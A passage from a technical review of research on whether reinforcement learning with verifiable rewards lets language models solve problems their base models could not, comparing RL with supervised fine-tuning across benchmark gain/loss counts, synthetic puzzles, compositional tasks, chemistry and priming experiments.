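| Discovery | gained / solved by the trained model = 12/150 | 8.0% |
| Balance of the two | harmonic mean of retention and discovery | 14.5% |
| Net change | (gained − lost) / solved by at least one model = (12 − 34)/184 | −12.0% |

The discovery rate can be misleading when the base model already solves nearly every question, and raw counts are easier to interpret. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 482 of the 500 questions before any further training, leaving 18 unsolved. SFT gained 15 of those 18, but its discovery rate was only 3.0% because the rate is calculated over all 500 questions.

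### The same problems, two ways of training

Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, both on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that lets rare tokens gain more probability in each update. It also discards groups of rollouts that all earn the same reward, so the model still learns nothing from a problem on which every rollout fails.

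The table shows the results with 256 answers per question.

| Benchmark (questions) | Solved by base | Gained by SFT | Lost by SFT | Gained by DAPO | Lost by DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 19 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 15 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC23 (40) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 482 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva (272) | 172 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 528 | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
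| All (1,547) | 1,256 | 101 | 50 | 48 | 112 |

SFT increased the total number of solved questions by 51 and had no net loss on any benchmark. DAPO reduced the total by 64, with net losses on four of the six benchmarks and gains of one question on one AIME set and two on the other.

With one attempt per question, the DAPO model scored 40.81% on Minerva and 85.0% on MATH-500, compared with 36.03% and 78.2% for the SFT model. By 16 attempts, the SFT model had overtaken it on both benchmarks, though each model had solved about half of the Minerva questions. With 240 more attempts, the SFT model solved 42 of its 132 remaining Minerva questions, while the DAPO model solved 11 of its 133.

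He, Liang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the dataset in *DeepMath-103K*, also found that RL gave higher single-attempt accuracy than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a more general base model of the same size. SFT with three solutions per problem raised its average accuracy on Minerva from 16.2% to 34.1%, while RL on the same base model raised it to 45.3%. RL scored higher than SFT on all six benchmarks in their comparison. They report only single-attempt accuracy, not coverage over many attempts.

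### Who wrote the solutions

Wu and colleagues do not say who wrote the solutions used to train their SFT model. Every problem in DeepMath-103K comes with three solutions by DeepSeek-R1, as He and colleagues explain, so the SFT model most likely imitated R1. If so, the experiment compares distillation with RL. Both methods used the same problems, but the SFT model was trained on R1's complete solutions, while the DAPO model was trained only on its own answers and whether each one was correct.

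R1 also helped DAPO a little, by confirming the answers used in its reward. He and colleagues kept a problem from their main sources only if all three R1 solutions ended in the same answer, which also had to match the original source's answer where there was one. During DAPO training, the model still had to generate its own solutions.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the difference, because they kept the base model, dataset and optimization settings the same. Their experiment can't establish this, since the objective and the source of the solutions changed together. A cleaner test would add a third copy of the model, fine-tuned on the base model's own correct answers to the same problems. If this copy also became able to solve many new questions, R1's solutions would not be needed to explain the gains. Kim and colleagues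 trained smaller models this way and found them less accurate on test questions than RL-trained models, but accuracy doesn't determine how many questions a model can solve in 256 attempts.

The missing control matters more for SFT's gains than for DAPO's losses. Training on R1's solutions could easily explain why the SFT model solved 101 new questions. The DAPO model's 112 losses are measured against the base model, so they don't depend on where the SFT data came from.

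The cause of those losses is less clear. Wu et al. do not state whether their DAPO run included a KL penalty. He et al. used none in their RL run from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lasted 500 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each. That is about 4.1 million answers, or 40 per problem over the whole run. If the DAPO run was similar in size, a problem that the base model solved once in 1,000 attempts would have had only about a 4% chance of getting even one correct answer during training, unless training on other problems raised the model's success rate on it.

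The gains from SFT probably don't come from memorized test questions. He and colleagues removed training problems that matched or paraphrased questions in many benchmarks, including the six in the table. Their raw data had contained 76.6% of MATH-500 and 35.7% of Minerva. The filter relied on a language model's judgment, so it may have missed some paraphrases.

### Chance and lucky answers

As with Kim and colleagues' hard questions, some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing. Chance alone would produce equal numbers of each on average, so an uneven split is evidence of a real change. If DAPO had left every success rate on Minerva unchanged, a split at least as uneven as its 12 gains and 34 losses would occur about 0.2% of the time. For SFT's 28 gains and 18 losses, the figure is 18%, so that improvement could easily be chance. On OlympiadBench, the probability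 is below 1% for both SFT's net gain and DAPO's net loss, so chance is unlikely to explain either. These calculations account only for randomness in sampling answers, and a second training run with the same method might give somewhat different counts.

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This happens less often when the model repeats the same wrong answer than when its wrong answers vary. RL tends to make final answers less varied, so some of DAPO's losses may be problems that the base model got right by lucky guessing. Lucky guesses can also affect training. He and colleagues found that DeepMath-103K includes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, on which a guess can earn the full reward.

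### Losses over the course of training

To see when losses occur, Wu and colleagues trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. This model had already learned from R1's answers. The table compares checkpoints from several steps with the starting model, again with 256 answers per question.

| Training step | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Gained, OlympiadBench | Lost, OlympiadBench | Gained, all six benchmarks | Lost, all six benchmarks |
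|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 30 | 86.7% | 13 | 22 | 25 | 38 |
| 150 | 85.5% | 10 | 27 | 22 | 41 |
| 210 | 82.8% | 9 | 44 | 18 | 64 |
| 300 | 79.7% | 5 | 61 | 12 | 90 |

Chance could explain much of the imbalance at step 30, but not the later growth, because every row uses the same starting counts. A question that the starting model solved by luck would tend to appear as a loss in every row, raising each row's loss count by a similar amount. Pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell by 2.5 points in the first 150 steps and by 5.8 in the next 150. Yue and colleagues also found that most of the drop came late in training.

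OlympiadBench accounts for most of the change. The model solved 39 of the 40 AMC23 questions at every step. On AIME 2025, it briefly rose one question above its starting count and ended one below it. On Minerva, losses rose from 11 to 15 between steps 30 and 300 while gains fell from 10 to 4, so coverage shrank mainly because the model stopped solving questions it had gained earlier.

These results show the opposite of the trend proposed in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025). In that paper's theory, early training strengthens answers that already work and may narrow what a model can solve, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. A run of 300 steps may be too short to reach the later phase.

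### Gains and losses in other RL-trained models

Wu and colleagues also tested public RL-trained models, including ProRL-1.5B, whose developers trained it for much longer and periodically reset its reference model. They tested every model on mathematics, and most also on science, code, logic and factual recall. Most models made 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark and model size, but OLMo-2-1B made only 256.

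| RL-trained model | Starting model | Questions | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | Distilled from R1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Distilled from R1 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-7B | Distilled from R1 | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Distilled from R1 | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-14B | Distilled from R1 | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | Phi-4-reasoning | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |
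| OLMo-2-1B | Tuned on preferences | 1,547 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR-7B (text and images) | Already fine-tuned | 1,304 | 3 | 4 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Both ProRL versions had a net loss of 127 questions, or 3.7% of the total. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models all had net losses below 2%. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, OLMo-2-1B and OVR-7B, chance alone could produce the difference between gains and losses.

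The starting models had also solved far more questions than they had failed, so there were more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the failed ones. AceReason-7B lost 2.0% and gained 4.4%, so by this measure it gained more than it lost. However, some of the unsolved questions may be impossible for any model of this size or have a faulty stored answer.

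Every starting model in the table had training beyond pretraining, and most had already been trained on R1's solutions. The survey therefore measures what RL changes after imitation has extended a model's accessible support. The training recipes it compares also differ in their problems, length limits and update rules, so its results can't be used to determine which component causes the losses.

#### What the lost questions have in common

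Losses were especially common on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained three questions and lost 26. RL on reasoning problems may have weakened the model's recall of facts. But some of the lost questions may be ones that the starting model had only guessed, since a model can guess a date or name correctly given 2,048 attempts, and ProRL's answers had become less varied. In 32 answers to a mathematics question, the entropy of its final answers averaged 0.66 nats, down from 1.30 before RL, which is roughly the difference between two and four equally common answers.

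Guessing is a poor explanation for the results on a Reasoning Gym puzzle that asks for powers of numbers, such as 1.5 raised to the 12th. The starting model solved all the questions within 32 attempts. ProRL scored higher than the starting model with up to eight attempts, but its score then stayed at 90.1% through 1,024 attempts. It consistently got the remaining tenth wrong, even though its training had included Reasoning Gym puzzles.

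Wu and colleagues also measured the models' perplexity on solutions by R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, where lower perplexity means a solution is more predictable to the model. On AIME 2024 problems that the starting model solved but ProRL did not, perplexity on Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 for the starting model to 2.12 for ProRL. On OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Perplexity on R1's solutions changed in the same directions. The results for Claude's solutions are better evidence, because the starting model had been trained to imitate R1, and almost any further training could make R1's style less likely. All these figures are rough, because they come from only three AIME 2024 problems and a few from OlympiadBench.

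#### Gains that more sampling did not erase

On one graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL mostly made its starting model's rare successes reliable. It solved 88.1% of the questions at the first attempt, while the starting model solved none. But the starting model solved 40.6% with 1,024 attempts and 90.1% with 4,096.

On Boxnet, a planning puzzle, however, ProRL solved 49.2% of the questions within 16,384 attempts, while its starting model solved 34.5% and was improving only slowly with more attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model may produce useful individual steps but rarely combine them into a complete plan, or that it may fail to write its plan in the format the checker requires. They corrected many formatting errors before scoring, so the format probably explains only part of the gap.

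## Experiments in which reinforcement learning went beyond the base model

As with Boxnet, researchers have reported that RL-trained models solved problems their starting models almost never solved in synthetic programs, rewriting rules, logic circuits and chemistry, with similar or larger gains. In these experiments, at least one premise of the six-choice example did not hold, usually because partial credit or easier problems let the model learn parts of an answer before it could produce a whole one.

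### Partial credit on a programming puzzle

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based their hardest test on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language in which a puller removes a color from the front of the tape and branches on it, and a painter adds a color to the end. They invented the language and the problems, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, a program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

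The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote no fully correct program for this family in 128 attempts per problem. Its true success rate on any single problem could still be as high as 2.3%. If the rate were the same for all 100 test problems, the 12,800 failures would put it below about one in 4,300.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 HAS problems, using 48 problems per step, 16 programs per problem and no KL penalty. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, training made no progress. They next set the reward to the share of tests a program passed. Even when every program was wrong, GRPO could then favor one that passed six tests out of ten over one that passed three. But the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. One likely reason is that a program can pass many tests without solving the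 problem. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejecting is correct.

Neither reward worked alone, but training succeeded when Sun and colleagues used partial credit first and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test problems. They call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalization after a long period of training with little visible progress.

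The model could have been producing a few correct programs before the jump, rather than suddenly discovering a strategy. Each step produced 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four correct ones per step, and 0.01% would supply about one every 13 steps. Under the reward gradient, the success rate also grows most slowly when success is rare. In an idealized case where a single logit controls the whole answer and the gradients are exact, a model that climbs from 0.01% to 50% spends about 99% of that time below 1%. Its learning curve would look like a long plateau followed by a jump, although the learning rule never changed.

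The baseline of 128 attempts is also small compared with the training run. The two stages had used about 570 rollouts per problem by the time of the jump, so the starting model might have solved some problems with as many attempts. The result would still matter, because a model that rarely or never succeeded became almost perfectly reliable.

#### When partial credit was unnecessary or insufficient

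Practice on related problems could replace the partial-credit warm-up. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate family asked for programs that recognize repeating color patterns. Its success rate on HAS stayed low when the intermediate family instead asked for programs that read the colors as binary digits and compare the number with a threshold. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, so similarity to the method needed for HAS probably mattered more than difficulty. The six-choice example leaves out this kind of transfer between prompts.

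The starting model occasionally solved problems in the pattern-recognition family. Rewarding only fully correct solutions improved it slowly and with setbacks, while giving partial credit for the first 100 steps made the improvement faster and steadier. On a harder family called PREPEND, the partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program during training. Partial credit therefore helps only if improving the partial score leads toward a complete solution.

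Sun and colleagues also trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with no partial credit. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems. After a plateau of about 200 steps, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practiced only separately, such as a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easy to combine because a program can merge separate modules. On problems with special periodic trajectories, its success rate stayed near zero. These scores average only four runs, so they show large gains in reliability but not what the starting model could have solved in hundreds of attempts.

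### Shortcuts in a controlled grammar

A pretrained model may have seen something similar to any given test problem, which makes it hard to tell what RL added. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a 12-layer Transformer, roughly a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B, from scratch on data they generated themselves.

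The data consist of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. If c expands to "ae" and a expands to "bc", the model can also contract "ae" to c and "bc" to a. It was pretrained on long random sequences of such steps, each applying one rule. It then had to contract a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule per step fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on. Solving the higher levels requires shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, such as contracting "bae" directly to a.

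The table shows how many of 16 test problems per level the pretrained model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At levels 4 and 5, the model failed all 32,768 attempts. If its success rate was the same on all of those problems, that rate was below about one in 10,900. After GRPO training on problems from levels 1 to 3 only, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

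The premise that prompts don't affect each other was false in this experiment. Level 1 made up 60% of the training problems, and the model could already solve many of them. Shortcuts that it learned on easier problems also shortened its solutions to harder ones. Partial credit can't explain this result, because the reward was 1 for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right letter and 0 otherwise. A reference reset can't explain it either, because a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) tied the model to the fixed pretrained model throughout.

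Abdulsalam and colleagues could follow this process because a program can classify every step as a single rule, a valid shortcut or an invalid step. Early in training, single-rule steps dominated the successful answers. Shortcuts that combine successive rules began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that apply several independent rules at once spread later. By the end, most of the model's shortcuts had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stable set rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

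During training, the model sampled each token from only its current five most probable tokens. Every token of a new shortcut must therefore have been among the top five when the model first wrote it, even if the complete solution was far too rare to observe.

#### Comparison with rejection fine-tuning

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on the successful ones with the SFT loss. Both methods used the same prompts, reward, group size and KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and gained its largest lead on the hardest problems.

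Rejection fine-tuning didn't fall behind because it tried too few shortcuts. It produced many, but most were invalid. The reward doesn't check individual steps, so an answer with an invalid step can still end in the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then imitates the whole answer. GRPO also uses the failures. In a group of G answers with n successes, suppose that a certain kind of step occurs in a of the successes and b of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO pushes the probability of that step in proportion to

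√(n(G − n)) × [a/n − b/(G − n)].

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut occurs in one success and both failures. The expression is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it makes the shortcut more likely. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would move the model in the same direction, so their difference comes from finite samples and repeated updates.

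This may also help explain why Kim and colleagues found that SFT on a base model's own correct answers improved test accuracy less than RL did. But their SFT used one fixed set of samples, while rejection fine-tuning here drew new samples as the model changed.

#### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data. A weight ρ determined how strongly the random sequences favored contractions over expansions. If a string allowed three equally weighted expansions and one contraction, the contraction had a probability of 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4, which was the setting in the main experiment. After pretraining at a low ρ, RL never reliably led to shortcuts. At higher values of ρ, shortcuts appeared earlier and became more common.

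A higher ρ makes contractions more frequent and more often consecutive. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues created pretraining data in which contractions were about as frequent as at ρ = 2 but less often consecutive. RL then performed about as poorly as at ρ = 1. The model needed to have seen contractions in sequence, which suggests that RL compressed short chains the model could already produce. Because only pretraining varied, this is the strongest evidence in these experiments that RL depends on specific things the base model has already learned.

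#### The same test with Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are built from logical operations such as AND and OR. They replaced the names of the operations with unfamiliar tokens. A round of SFT taught the model what these tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time, but demonstrated none of the shortcuts that they later examined. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO, using a reward for the correct final form and a limit of 128 tokens.

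The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit. On circuits whose step-by-step solutions were one, two, three or four lines too long, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at these four levels in 16 attempts. Each success used at least one valid shortcut, and a solution counted only if every step was correct.

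The next table shows how often the trained model correctly used four shortcuts on test circuits where they applied.

| Shortcut | Required during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had not simply memorized strings. It also extended what it had learned to a third shortcut, which, like the two it had practiced, removes an expression with a constant value. It never used the fourth, which relies on a different principle.

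These circuits are difficult because of the token limit. The starting model solved nearly all the circuits that fit within it, so with a higher limit it could probably have solved many of the others one operation at a time. GRPO made the model reliably use a method it had rarely used before, but did not necessarily make the circuits solvable for the first time.

### Composing known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Each skill was a function that turns one string into another. The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training and then practiced with RL. When the RL problems used only one function at a time, the model became very good at them but could not combine functions. When the problems required two functions in sequence, the model learned to apply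 pairs that had not appeared in RL training, and also combinations of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data produced neither ability.

The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. This suggests the model learned a general procedure, such as computing the inner function first and using its result in the next step.

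Learning one general procedure can make many improbable answers likely. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 90% of the time, but works through the functions in order in only 5% of its answers and fails in the rest. Its success rate on two-function problems is then about 4%, and 28% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If RL trains the model to always work in order, its success rate rises to 81% on two-function problems and 59% on five-function problems, even if training included no five-function problems.

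Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether a model needs to see examples of combined skills before RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports Yuan and colleagues. Qwen and Llama models that had SFT only on separate skills learned to combine those skills through RL on combined problems. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 36.9% this way, compared with 10.5% after SFT on combined problems.

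In two other experiments, RL made little or no progress without such examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) chained arithmetic problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the SFT data contained some two-part chains, but RL on the longer chains brought no improvement if the data contained only the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone stayed below 3% on strings that required four functions, even after 80 million tokens. SFT on combinations of functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% within half as many tokens.

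These results are consistent with each other if RL requires the model to sometimes solve the simplest combination in training. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, while the unsuccessful runs started with chains of three or more parts. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues' model may also have learned to combine operations during pretraining. No experiment has isolated either difference, so it is unclear which matters more.

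The evidence more consistently shows that training on separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found this with problems about data structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. The bouncing-ball programs are an exception, perhaps because merging two pieces of code requires no new method.

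How hard a problem is for RL to learn depends on how its skills are combined as well as how many it requires. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. RL-trained models generalized to problems with more numbers than they had trained on and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that divide the work evenly between two parts before those with long chains of nested operations, and some of the nested structures remained difficult.

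Yuan and colleagues also argue that negative results based on pass@k come from tasks on which the base model already does well. This applies to Kim and colleagues' main test, which left little room for improvement. It applies less well to Minerva, where Wu and colleagues' base model failed to solve more than a third of the questions and DAPO still lost more questions than it gained.

### Prolonged training in ProRL

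In ProRL (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Sun and colleagues, the evidence comes from tasks on which the starting model did poorly, specifically Reasoning Gym puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

ProRL's recipe departed from several assumptions of the six-choice example at once. The long run provided more rollouts, the mixture of problems allowed skills to transfer, and the reference resets let the model move farther from its starting point. Only the extra rollouts and the transfer could have produced a first success on a problem that was truly out of reach. The claim that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve is plausible for particular puzzles, and the Boxnet result supports it, but Wu and colleagues' independent counts across many benchmarks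 show more questions lost than gained. ProRL is therefore better evidence that RL can expand what a model can solve on some tasks than that prolonged training does so in general.

### Chemistry from zero initial success

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters based on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. One of its tasks is retrosynthesis, which means proposing a reaction that produces a target molecule from ingredients chemists can buy. The reward function looks up the ingredients in a catalog and uses a separate model to predict the reaction's product, which must match the target.

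In an early experiment, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on this task with RL alone. Its accuracy rose from zero until it regularly found correct reactions. They conclude that RL can create new behaviors through trial and error, even when the model lacks prior knowledge.

This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the paper doesn't report how many answers were sampled when the model initially failed. The later retrosynthesis run used 384 answers per step. If a model succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, about two-thirds of those steps would contain no success, and its accuracy curve would appear to start at zero. The starting model's general pretraining also probably included some chemistry. In the later runs, answers in the wrong format received no reward. If the early run used the same rule, formatting may have caused some of the first failures.

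A first success is also easier in this task than in the six-choice example, because many different reactions can be correct for one molecule. Narayanan and colleagues generated the target molecules by applying known reaction types to purchasable ingredients, so a model that learned one type could use it on many targets. Success on an easy molecule could then help the model solve harder ones.

The researchers did not rely on RL alone for the final model. They began with SFT on 14,021 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trained specialist models with RL. One specialist received partial credit of 0.5 for a molecule that had the right formula but failed another requirement, while the retrosynthesis specialist received no such credit. The researchers also kept a buffer of problems on which the current model had recently produced both successes and failures. In a test on reaction prediction,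 this raised the share of rollout groups that provided a learning signal from about 30% to between 50% and 60%. The buffer can make RL much more efficient once a model sometimes succeeds, but a problem enters it only after rollouts on that problem have earned different rewards.

### Recombined ingredients or new behavior

Researchers disagree about whether these results show new behavior or a recombination of existing abilities, partly because they define "new" differently. If a behavior is new when the base model can't produce it within a stated number of attempts, the grammar experiment is a clear case, since the base model found no complete solution in 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels. That result does not fit the claim that RL only makes already accessible answers more reliable. In Li and Liu's terms, these models crossed a barrier by learning useful steps separately.

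If a behavior counts as new only when the model also lacks its components, none of these experiments shows that RL created a new behavior. The models could already apply single rules, remove single operations or edit strings with single functions. Even in Manufactoria, where the language was new, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the instructions in its prompt and had probably learned about pattern matching from ordinary programming. The failures also suggest that RL depends on components the model already has. RL did not lead to shortcuts when pretraining included too few consecutive contractions, and it did not help with PREPEND or the Boolean simplification based on a different principle.

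The recombination account is therefore the better supported of the two, but it can become impossible to disprove, because anyone can say after a success that the necessary ingredients must have been present and after a failure that they were missing. The account can predict results only if researchers measure the ingredients before RL begins. Abdulsalam and colleagues came closest to this in their pretraining experiment, where they changed one ingredient and observed the effect. For larger models, researchers could measure how often the base model completes each intermediate step and then test whether those rates predict which problems RL will solve.

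Recombining familiar steps can still be very useful in practice, since most proofs and programs consist of them, and a developer may not care whether a working solution contains a new step. The compute required is a more serious limitation. Sun and colleagues' runs needed 16 H100 processors for about three days per 1,000 training steps to teach a 4-billion-parameter model one family of puzzles, whose solutions a person could have demonstrated. They did not compare these runs with SFT on a few correct programs.

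Results from frontier laboratories can't settle whether RL goes beyond the base model while their base models and training data remain private. For example, Sun and colleagues tested four models on the medium Manufactoria problems, and only OpenAI's GPT-5 had more than negligible success. That success might come from pretraining, demonstrations or RL, and outside researchers can't sample from GPT-5's base model to find out.

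## Demonstrations before and during reinforcement learning

Where RL went beyond the base model, it built on steps that the model could already take. If a model lacks those steps or takes them too rarely, developers can demonstrate them first through SFT and then switch to RL. The demonstrations only have to make the model succeed often enough for some rollouts to earn a reward.

This can take very little imitation, as the six-choice example shows. In the earlier idealized calculation, three steps of SFT raise the probability of each choice from 0.1 to 0.53, and that of the whole answer from one in a million to about 2%. About one in six groups of eight rollouts then contains at least one correct answer, and RL can continue from there.

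### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave this reason for a supervised stage in *Constitutional AI* (2022), well before the current debate about RLVR. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain its objections instead of answering evasively, and to do so without human labels for harmful answers.

Bai and colleagues started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, then critiqued and revised it four times, each time using a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers, and trained the result with RL. The reward came from a preference model that had learned to score harmlessness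 from another model's judgments.

According to Bai and colleagues, the main purpose of the supervised stage was to change the distribution of the model's answers, "to reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the RL stage. They also expected more principles to make the answers more varied and so help exploration, but they did not measure this effect.

The helpful model wrote these demonstrations itself. It usually gave harmful answers to the harmful requests, but it could write harmless ones when also instructed to criticize and revise its answers. SFT then made harmless answers common without those instructions. A behavior that is rare under the training prompt may therefore be common under a more detailed prompt, and developers can use the answers to the detailed prompt as demonstrations.

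The RL runs that Bai and colleagues compared don't isolate the effect of the supervised stage, because the runs that started directly from a pretrained model used a different reward, based on human rather than AI feedback on harmlessness. Exploration was also easier than with a pass-or-fail reward. A preference model usually gives two bad answers different scores, so RL can favor the less harmful one even when neither is acceptable.

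### Reasoning habits in the Countdown game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the effect of demonstrations more directly. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training on the Countdown number game, using PPO for 250 steps with four rollouts per prompt. In Countdown, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

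To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backward from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. It even showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times larger and still rarely backtracked. Around step 30 of RL, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate, with more checking and backtracking. Llama showed little sign of these behaviors throughout training.

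Backtracking helps in this game because it lets a model try more than one combination of numbers in a single answer. Suppose each combination has a 5% chance of reaching the target. An answer that stops after one combination succeeds 5% of the time, while one that tries up to 20 succeeds 64% of the time. RL can strengthen backtracking because answers that use it earn more reward, but only if such answers appear among the rollouts. If one answer in 1,000 backtracks, a set of four rollouts includes one only 0.4% of the time.

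#### Priming with right and wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a small set of examples before RL, which they call priming. The examples were solutions to Countdown problems, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display chosen habits. One set showed all four habits, another showed only backtracking, and three more combined backtracking with one other habit. Two control sets replaced the reasoning, one with nothing and the other with as many placeholder tokens as there were tokens in the four-habit examples. The researchers also made a version of the four-habit set in which every solution ended in a wrong answer.

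| Examples given to Llama before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Empty reasoning or placeholder tokens | about 30–35% |
| All four habits | similar to Qwen or higher |
| All four habits, only wrong answers | same as with the ordinary four-habit set |

The placeholder result shows that longer answers alone were not enough. The result with wrong answers shows that the examples did not need to include any correct solutions. The examples demonstrated a way of searching, and the reward during RL then favored searches that reached the target. SFT alone would not provide this correction, since it raises the probability of wrong final answers as readily as that of useful checks.

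In the model primed with all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. When priming had paired one of those two only with backtracking, that habit persisted. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the habits it had shown before. A poor set of demonstrations can therefore remove behaviors that RL would otherwise have strengthened.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits cause the improvement. The evidence is strong within Countdown, because they changed the examples and kept the RL training the same. But Countdown suits trial and error unusually well, since a model can test a candidate solution with simple arithmetic, and they acknowledge that other tasks may depend on other habits. The wrong solutions probably also contained a lot of correct material, such as valid arithmetic and sensible intermediate steps, so the result doesn't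 mean that demonstration quality is irrelevant.

#### Changing the pretraining data instead

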